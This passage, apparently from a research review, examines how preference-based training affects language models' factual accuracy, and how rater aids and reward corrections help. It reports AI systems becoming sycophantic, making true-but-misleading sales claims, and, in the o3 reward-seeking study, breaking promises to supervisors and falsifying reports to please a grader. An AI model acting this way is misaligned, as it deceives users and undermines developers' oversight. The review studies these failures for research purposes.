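where $r$ is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The result is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by about 0.29. A model that says yes to almost everything will score high on this index whatever it believes, so the number partly restates the table. But the researchers found that the model's beliefs had changed much less than its claims. On that evidence, the training made it less honest and left its knowledge mostly intact.

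The trained assistant also used more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. According to a language model that judged the conversations, the share containing such statements rose by 57.8 percentage points after training. The presence of such statements in a conversation was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the scale of customer benefit before training and 0.89 afterwards. Checking each statement separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because every statement may be true.

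The effect was much smaller outside shopping. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants, the four types of misleading language that Liang and colleagues studied became 8 to 10 points more common. On political questions, the increase was 4 to 10 points. These smaller differences are less certain, because people hardly agreed about what counted as misleading (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). In *RLHS*, a similar model's average score on a set of tests for made-up content fell only from 0.44 to 0.43.

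The shopping experiment is close to a worst case. The simulated customer could check nothing except perhaps the price, a positive answer was always more welcome than a negative one, and the reward depended only on the customer's preference. The experiment fits Lang and colleagues' result for raters who can't see the deciding fact. Ordinary RLHF covers many kinds of request, and on some of them raters can see when an answer is wrong.

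### Users' votes as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

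OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The Arena votes also lean towards agreement. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and calls the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

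The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, so we can't isolate the effect of user feedback. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't identify the main reward, so we can't conclude that paid annotators' preferences had kept the model from flattering people. Neither account reports how often the model's factual statements were wrong.

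OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. It was therefore using one form of user approval to check a model trained partly on another. Participants in the shopping study also failed to notice a problem, giving both assistants similar ratings before they knew the outcome. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as sycophancy and made-up content as grounds for blocking a release, even when users react favourably.

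In another case from the same month, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes, as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports, but Meta had released a different version to the public. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". The public version came 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

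LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. They show longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place difference between the versions suggests that tuning a model for conversation can greatly change its popularity, but it doesn't show whether the tuned version was less accurate. To find out, someone would have to check the facts in both versions' answers to the same prompts.

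### Siding with the grader

A model could become more convincing by repeating habits that earned high rewards, without representing its raters. It could also learn what its grader is looking for and adapt to that. This is more worrying for accuracy, because such a model might be careful with facts only where it expects someone to check them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this kind of behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

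The test changes what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, so any difference in the copies' behavior should come from these beliefs. The contrast between the grader and the leaders also matters, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that everyone else shares them.

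Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that was hard to finish without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewards completion, its odds of breaking a promise doubled in the early version and rose by a factor of about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly than earlier ones did when those preferences conflicted with those of users or company leaders. The difference between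 versions was much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

These results come from one training run of one model, and Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed the model's beliefs. The study is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do what its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. But it used an automatic code grader instead of human raters, and its tasks, which were about promises, reports and style, did not measure factual accuracy.

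Researchers could adapt the method by giving one copy of a chat model the belief that raters look up every claim, and another copy the belief that raters judge by overall impression. If the second copy made more false statements about things both copies know, this would show that the model's accuracy depends on whether it expects raters to check its claims.

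## Can raters be given enough help to judge facts well?

Some kinds of help make raters better at judging facts, but the gains so far are modest and depend on what the raters see. In a Google DeepMind study, people working with an AI fact-checker reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. When raters also saw the checker's explanations and verdicts, they often copied its mistakes.

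More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a more accurate model. Most studies of AI checkers, AI critics and debate have measured only how accurate the judgements were. Researchers have trained and tested models using three other methods: marking errors sentence by sentence, making the model quote its sources, and collecting feedback after simulating an answer's consequences.

### Sending people the hard cases

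Jain and colleagues' raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly without assistance. The researchers also built an AI checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

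The checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while the raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). The checker's confidence predicted its accuracy well. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these 280 sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

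The checker was about 92% accurate on the other 1,638 sentences, so asking people about those would have lowered accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the measured gain may be slightly too large. People may also outperform a stronger checker on fewer sentences.

### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing raters the checker's work. Each group saw only one version and had about 72 people on average. A tenth group worked without help. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 hard sentences.

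| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus explanations and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper does not report the 45%, but it can be calculated from the other figures in its row, since the checker judged 60.5% of these sentences correctly. Explanations and verdicts helped raters most when the checker was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. On sentences this hard, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

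Raters given search results or quotations have to draw their own conclusions. This evidence can be useful even when the checker's conclusion is wrong, which may be why these raters did no worse on the sentences the checker got wrong. Raters given an explanation can accept its summary of the evidence without reading the sources. Raters who saw only search results took the longest over each sentence, which suggests that they were reading the results.

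When the checker was wrong about a sentence, showing raters its verdict alone did not significantly reduce their accuracy, but showing the verdict with a confidence score did. Raters relied on the checker's wrong verdicts even though the interface warned them in several places that it could be mistaken, and paying them a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this reliance.

These figures suggest that showing raters explanations and verdicts together is rarely useful. If raters' accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same, showing both would beat showing quotations alone only where the checker is right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the checker's verdict would be more accurate than the assisted rater's. This calculation is rough, because raters probably do better on easier sentences, but it shows why help that looks good on average can be the wrong choice for the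 cases raters are given.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it looks from the headline result. Of the nine forms of help, only quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, and if none of the nine worked, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a result this strong. The six-point gain on 280 sentences also amounts to less than one point on the full set.

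To get enough votes for a majority, Jain and colleagues reran the version with quotations. The majority judged 84.5% of the hard sentences correctly, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. This round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the two-point difference from the first round's 89.3%.

### Why the benefit faded with practice

A later round supports that explanation. By then, unassisted raters were right about 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining their majority verdicts with the checker's gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and adding quotations raised that only to 90.5%. With practice, raters had probably become better at finding and reading sources themselves, so the checker's selection saved them work but gave them little new information.

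The checker's verdicts could still mislead raters. Practised raters who saw its full output, including its confidence, were right about only 70.0% of the hard sentences, significantly fewer than practised raters who worked alone. A developer who tested this kind of help on beginners and kept using it could make experienced raters less accurate.

AI judges also benefit less from help when they are already more accurate. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges a tool that checks claims by searching the web, and tested them on the pairs of answers with planted errors. With a simple prompt, the tool raised GPT-4o's agreement with the truth from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, it raised agreement only from 78% to 80%.

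### Critics that find errors and invent them

A critic is a model that points out possible errors in an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained mainly to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked several critiques of each altered program. They could easily tell which critiques had found the bugs because they had inserted them themselves. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

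CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT reported more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from its comments and could delete or edit them, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

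Critic models that caught more real bugs generally also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by selecting longer or shorter critiques, but they don't know which balance would produce the best training labels.

The study also tested answers that weren't about code. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", and where it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they found a problem that serious only 6% of the time.

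Some of that difference may come from how the answers were chosen, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted an invented problem, just as Jain and colleagues' raters accepted wrong verdicts. Still, many of these answers probably contained errors that the first contractor had missed, and a critic is a cheap way to choose which answers to check again.

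McAleese and colleagues did not train ChatGPT on the improved labels, because comparing training with and without the critics' help would have been too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which collecting more labels wouldn't remove.

### Answers that quote their sources

A model can also supply the evidence for its own answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, open links and copy passages. It then wrote an answer based on those passages. Labellers judged how well the passages supported the answer, and did not have to research the subject themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that this is easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true, and that labellers agree more often because the procedure is clearer.

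OpenAI trained WebGPT on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to select one. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, both higher than GPT-3's scores.

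This tests a trained model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of better labels. Unlike GPT-3, WebGPT could search the web, so it might have been more accurate even with careless raters. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure how often WebGPT made things up, because labellers found it hard to spot subtle cases.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) required GopherCite, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, to quote its source word for word. They enforced this by letting the model produce only text from the retrieved page whenever it was quoting. Raters marked whether an answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show it was true, then chose the better of two answers.

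| Test questions | Supervised training only | After reinforcement learning | Best system, selecting from many answers | Best system, when it answers only about 70% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% | about 90% |
| Requests for an explanation | 36.4% | 46.3% | 66.9% | about 80% |

The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning on human preferences raised this share by about 10 points in both tests, but each test had fewer than 125 questions, so the margins of error are about 7 points. Using the reward model to choose which answers to withhold also worked fairly well, as the last column shows.

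However, GopherCite did not become more truthful on TruthfulQA. Menick and colleagues explain that a document can support a false claim, for example when it describes a fictional world. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, while OpenAI told WebGPT's labellers to look for trustworthy sources. That may be one reason only WebGPT improved on this test, but the two projects also differed in their models and scoring.

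WebGPT sometimes relied on bad sources too. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The answer may have followed its source closely, so a rater who only compared the two could have approved it.

A genuine quotation from a good source can also mislead if the rest of the page qualifies it. GopherCite's reward model was given the quotation but not the full document, because the researchers wanted it to have the same information as the raters. If the next sentence on the page withdrew the claim, the reward model could not detect this.

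Training can make such problems more common. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that labellers find convincing, even if most of the evidence contradicts them. Suppose 5% of the pages about a question support a false answer. A model that reads 20 randomly chosen pages about the question has a 64% chance of finding at least one it can quote for that answer. A rater who sees only that page can't tell whether the other 19 disagree. Raters may also trust the answer more because it has a citation, as users of search models seem to do.

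### When debate helps

Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy for one-sided evidence. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, so one can win by pointing out what the other's quotations leave out.

Jain and colleagues tested a simple version, in which raters saw the checker's case for calling a sentence accurate next to its case for calling it inaccurate. The raters judged 64.9% of the hard sentences correctly, slightly fewer than without help. The checker did not mislead them, but they may have ignored it. They had at least twice as much to read as with any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the checker to argue for both sides.

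*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with longer debates. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, read a three-round debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one statement, whether true or false, accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%.

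The rise is statistically significant, but it's unclear how much the judges learned. They started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused them and they had guessed the second time. With about 100 judges in each experiment, the margin of error on their final accuracy is about 10 points, so they could have done no better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

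Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance.

In the earlier experiments they reviewed, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. One 2026 study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising the right answer. Short debates without full access to the information didn't improve accuracy, and when debaters and judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A rater with no time to read the sources has much less information than a model that has read them, so debate could be useful for checking facts.

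People can judge contested factual claims fairly well with the help of a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates. All five kinds of judge in the study, one human and four AI, did better with debate than with a single adviser.

Researchers have only recently begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. We can't tell from either result whether training on people's verdicts would make a model more accurate about facts.

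### Marking the sentence that is wrong

Raters can also give more informative labels if they mark each error instead of choosing the better answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback by training models on each. Workers saw a question, some reference passages and a model's answer. They marked irrelevant or repetitive text, statements that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and missing information. The same group of workers also chose between pairs of answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

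A separate reward model learned each type of error. The total reward for an answer, leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, is

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(j)$$

where $R_k(j)$ is the score for error type $k$ in segment $j$ of the answer, and $w_k$ is the weight for that type. The factual reward model gives each sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it does, with a weight of 0.5. If one of four sentences is false, the factual part of the reward is therefore 1 instead of 2, and the penalty falls on the false sentence. An ordinary reward model gives one score for the whole answer, so training has to work out which sentence caused it.

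The specific labels were also easier to learn. The factual reward model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly, while the reward model trained on overall preferences predicted 57.2% of the workers' choices. These figures are for different tasks, but 57.2% is not far above guessing.

Wu and colleagues then trained T5-large, a small language model, with each kind of reward. The table shows the share of sentences in which their factual reward model found no error.

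| Training | Sentences without a detected factual error |
|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 written answers | 74.9% |
| Supervised, all 3,853 written answers | 75.6% |
| RLHF on overall preferences | 78.1% |
| RLHF on marked errors | 81.6% |

These scores favour the last method, because it trained the model with the same reward model that produced them. But workers who checked 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors after training on marked errors. Training on ordinary preferences also greatly reduced factual errors, which suggests that such preferences can improve accuracy when raters have the relevant passages and look for errors before choosing.

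Accuracy also depended on the weights for the other types of error. More weight on relevance made answers shorter and lowered the factual score to 76.0%, while less weight made them longer and raised the score to 86.0%. Longer biographies had made Llama 2 less accurate, but it was writing from memory, whereas T5-large could copy the extra details from its passages.

The study's main limitation is that the passages contained the information needed to answer the questions, so workers could check claims without searching and the model didn't have to recall anything. It's unclear whether marking errors would help as much with open questions, where raters miss most of the errors they would need to mark.

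### Judging an answer by its consequences

Raters can also wait until they know how an answer turned out. Liang and colleagues used this idea to train the shopping assistant that left customers better off than the one trained on immediate ratings. Letting real customers act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so another model simulates what the customer does next and what happens as a result. The rater, also a model in this case, gives feedback after seeing the simulated outcome.

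The method works because the simulator doesn't rely on the assistant's description of a product, so exaggeration can't change whether the product has the feature the customer wanted.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback gets closer to the true value of an answer as raters see more of its consequences. If a rater sees $N$ steps ahead and each later step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the consequences they don't see can change the comparison between two answers by at most

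$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards for one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that the rater sees the real consequences, which a simulation may get wrong.

A fairly poor simulator was good enough for the shopping task. When Llama 2 7B learned from immediate feedback through reinforcement learning, the average benefit to simulated customers was −0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the feedback was instead based on simulated outcomes, the average was 0.18 with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator and 0.12 with Llama 2 7B itself.

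Llama 3 8B had trained only on shopping conversations, but the researchers also tested whether it became more accurate on other topics. The first row of the table averages several tests of made-up content, and the other rows show how well the model recognised made-up content in different kinds of text.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
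| TrustLLM, average | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval, answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Feedback after simulated outcomes gave the best score in every row, but some of its advantage over immediate feedback came from the fact that immediate feedback lowered scores. On HaluEval's question-answering task, for example, feedback after simulated outcomes improved on the untrained model by only 0.01. All of the HaluEval scores are close to 0.5, which a model would get by guessing.

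Simulated consequences are most useful when someone acts on an answer and the result shows whether it was true. A customer who buys a television soon learns whether it has an 8K screen, and the experiment had a table of product features that listed this. Someone who reads the wrong birth date for a little-known actor may never learn that it's wrong. A simulator could reveal that mistake only if it had the right date, and then it could check the answer directly.

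## Can the reward be corrected for format, agreement and noisy labels?

Developers can compensate for random labelling errors and reduce a reward model's preference for length, lists or agreement without collecting new labels. These corrections make a model more accurate only if the labels contain some information about which answer is true. Few studies have tested whether the corrections improve accuracy, and one of the clearest measured gains is less than a percentage point on TruthfulQA.

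### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Random flips pull every preference in the data towards an even split, and two changes to the DPO loss allow for this. Let $m$ be the margin by which the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, measured in implied reward. Ordinary DPO minimises $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. If a share $e$ of the labels flip at random, label smoothing instead minimises

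$$(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$$

The second term is the loss the pair would have had with the opposite label. On a single labelled pair, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin, so it may memorise a wrong label. With smoothing at $e = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 4$ (about 1.4) and rises beyond that.

Smoothing limits memorisation but doesn't undo the pull towards an even split. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

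$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the one the original labels would have given, as long as $e$ is below one half. The table shows the result of training with each loss when $e = 0.2$. In the second column, careful raters would prefer the better answer 70% of the time, and random flips reduce this to 62%. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which raters choose a polished false answer 60% of the time and the starting model gives it 30% of the time.

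| Loss | Learned preference for the better answer | Learned preference for the polished falsehood | Share of false answers after training at $b = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62% | 60% | 76% |
| Label smoothing | 57% | 56% | 59% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 70% | 67% | 93% |

The corrected loss recovers the true preference when the raters' errors are random. When raters share a bias toward the polished falsehood, the loss treats their 60% preference for it as a stronger preference weakened by random errors, and so makes the model worse. Smoothing does less harm in that case only because it weakens every preference, including the correct ones.

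Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels and the final scores, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. The corrected loss scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. The researchers also tested dialogue, but neither test measured factual accuracy.

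The correction needs more data because it amplifies the effect of flipped labels as well as correct ones. At a flip rate of $e$, it needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 25 times as many when 40% of labels are flipped. It also needs an estimate of the flip rate. The researchers knew the rate because they had set it themselves, but a developer would have to tune it on held-out comparisons. If the same misconception affects those comparisons, tuning won't reveal it.

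### Trusting raters who agree with each other

Raters differ in how careful they are, so it is crude to assume the same flip rate for all of them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each rater. The method assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference. It alternates between estimating these preferences from the votes and estimating how often each rater matches them, until the estimates settle.

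The method then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. If $p$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, leaving out ties, the weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(1-H)\right], \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

with the scaling used in the main experiments. A unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and an even split 0.5.

This works well against a careless rater, but it can backfire when most raters share an error. Suppose five people each label the same 100 comparisons between a true and a false answer. On 80, everyone chooses the true answer. On the other 20, the false answer repeats a popular misconception, and four raters choose it. The fifth checks the facts and chooses the true answer.

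The fifth rater is right every time and the others are right 80% of the time. The method would estimate the reverse, because it assumes that raters err independently, which makes one person making 20 mistakes far more likely than four people making the same 20 mistakes. The method would therefore label the false answer as better in all 20 comparisons and give those comparisons a weight of 0.67. If the fifth rater had believed the misconception too, the weight would be 0.88, the same as for the comparisons that everyone got right, and training would reinforce the error more strongly.

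With Llama 3 8B and comparisons from 227 raters, the method raised DPO's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. These scores are win rates judged by language models. Huang and colleagues trained only on ratings of helpfulness. Their second dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person. We can't tell from these results whether the raters they counted as reliable were better at judging facts.

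### Trusting the model's own expectations

A wrong label may be misleading about only a few words in an answer. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers about Australia's capital, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney. Most of the words in either answer are harmless, and the word "Sydney" makes the second answer false.

PORT gives each position in the two answers its own weight. It ranks the probability that the model assigns to each token against all the other tokens in the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $F_{\text{chosen}}$ and $F_{\text{rejected}}$ are the ranks of the two tokens at one position, the weight with the published settings is

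$$w = 1.5\,\exp\!\left[0.3\,(F_{\text{chosen}} - F_{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

If the model gives "Canberra" a rank of 0.9 and "Sydney" a rank of 0.3, a correct label has a weight of 1.80 at that position and a flipped label has a weight of 1.25. But if the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital, the ranks are reversed and the correct label has the lower weight. The method therefore gives less weight to labels that would correct the model's errors. It also compares tokens by position, so it compares unrelated words once the two sentences diverge.

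Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in one dataset at random and trained Llama 2 7B on the result. PORT's win rate, judged by GPT, was 67.6%, compared with 62.1% for noise-corrected DPO and 56.8% for ordinary DPO. On the newer Qwen3 4B, PORT matched the best of the other methods. It also did best when close comparisons were more likely to be flipped. The other measures were a reward model's scores and the share of safe answers, so the study did not test whether models trained this way get more facts right.

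### Taking length and formatting out of the reward

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. A good value of $\alpha$ is hard to find, because the relationship between reward and length changes as the policy changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, therefore correct the reward model itself. They give it two outputs, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and train the sum of the two to predict raters' choices. An extra term in the loss,

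$$\left|\rho(r_Q, L)\right| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's towards one. Before reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length output.

This lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01 on comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The reward model still predicted 69.2% of raters' choices, down from 70.1%. Where raters had chosen the shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%.

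Chen and colleagues also measured truthfulness, by training Vicuna 7B against each reward model and comparing versions that wrote answers of similar length.

| Average answer length | TruthfulQA, ordinary reward model | TruthfulQA, ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| 230 tokens | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| 245 tokens | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 260 tokens | 33.7% | 34.6% |

The starting model scored 32.7%. ODIN's advantage is six to eight of the test's 817 questions, which could be chance. MMLU scores hardly changed with either reward model.

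Two later studies found similar results. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), correcting the reward model's format biases improved TruthfulQA scores in three of four settings. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that removing length bias did not harm knowledge or reasoning after reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a model would invent fewer details about obscure subjects.

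Formatting is harder to correct for than length because every answer has a length, but many batches contain no bold type, which leaves nothing to correlate with the reward. When Zhang and colleagues applied the two-output method to bold type, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. They solved most of this problem by grouping the formatted pairs together and skipping the correction elsewhere. Accuracy recovered to 98.0%, and bold text beat the same text in plain type 54.5% of the time, compared with 89% without any correction.

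Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data. The resulting reward model was less accurate in all four categories of RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of these corrections affected factual accuracy.

### Teaching the reward model with counterexamples

Another approach adds training examples in which the answer with the misleading feature loses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure the bias toward each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers, changing only that feature as far as possible. They compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 of the resulting pairs per feature.

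The correction used existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, such as jargon or padding. The rejected answer was rewritten to include it, and the original chosen answer still counted as better. These pairs differ in quality as well as in the added feature, so the reward model learns that the feature doesn't make a worse answer better.

After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases on average, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the corrected reward models to train a language model.

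Their results for flattery show why agreement with people is a poor measure of progress in factual accuracy. The reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the correction made them choose such answers even less often. This counted as a worse result because the target was human preference. Most of these prompts expressed opinions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the correction would have made factual answers more accurate.

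The correction for vagueness might reduce accuracy. Before the correction, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, often scoring broad claims above specific ones. Specific answers are usually more useful, but a model needs to know the details to give them accurately. When training made Llama 2's biographies more detailed, most of the added claims were false.

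Earlier methods for removing length bias can overcorrect, making a reward model prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this by testing reward models on correct answers of different lengths paired with wrong ones. The paper's own method finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and uses it to adjust the reward. In a controlled test, this reduced the preference for short wrong answers without lowering accuracy.

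### What remains when the cue is gone

Even after a perfect correction for style, the reward reflects only what the raters knew about the facts. The polished false answer in the earlier example had a reward lead of about 0.4. All of that lead comes from polish if the raters never notice the error, but if they sometimes notice it, polish might add 0.8 and the error subtract 0.4.

Before any correction, training has the same effect whether raters sometimes noticed the error or never did. Once the developer removes the reward for polish, the share of false answers at $b = 5$ falls from 30% to about 5% if raters sometimes noticed the error. If they never noticed it, the two answers have equal rewards and the share stays at 30%, however many labels the developer has.

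Some labels do contain information about errors, since Findeis and colleagues' annotators usually preferred the answer without the planted error. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have missed most errors, and correcting for length can't recover information about errors that raters missed.

Removing a cue can also remove information about truth. ODIN pushes the correlation between its quality score and length to zero even if the longer answers in the data are more accurate. A developer would need a separate measure of accuracy to know how much of the correlation to keep.

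### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

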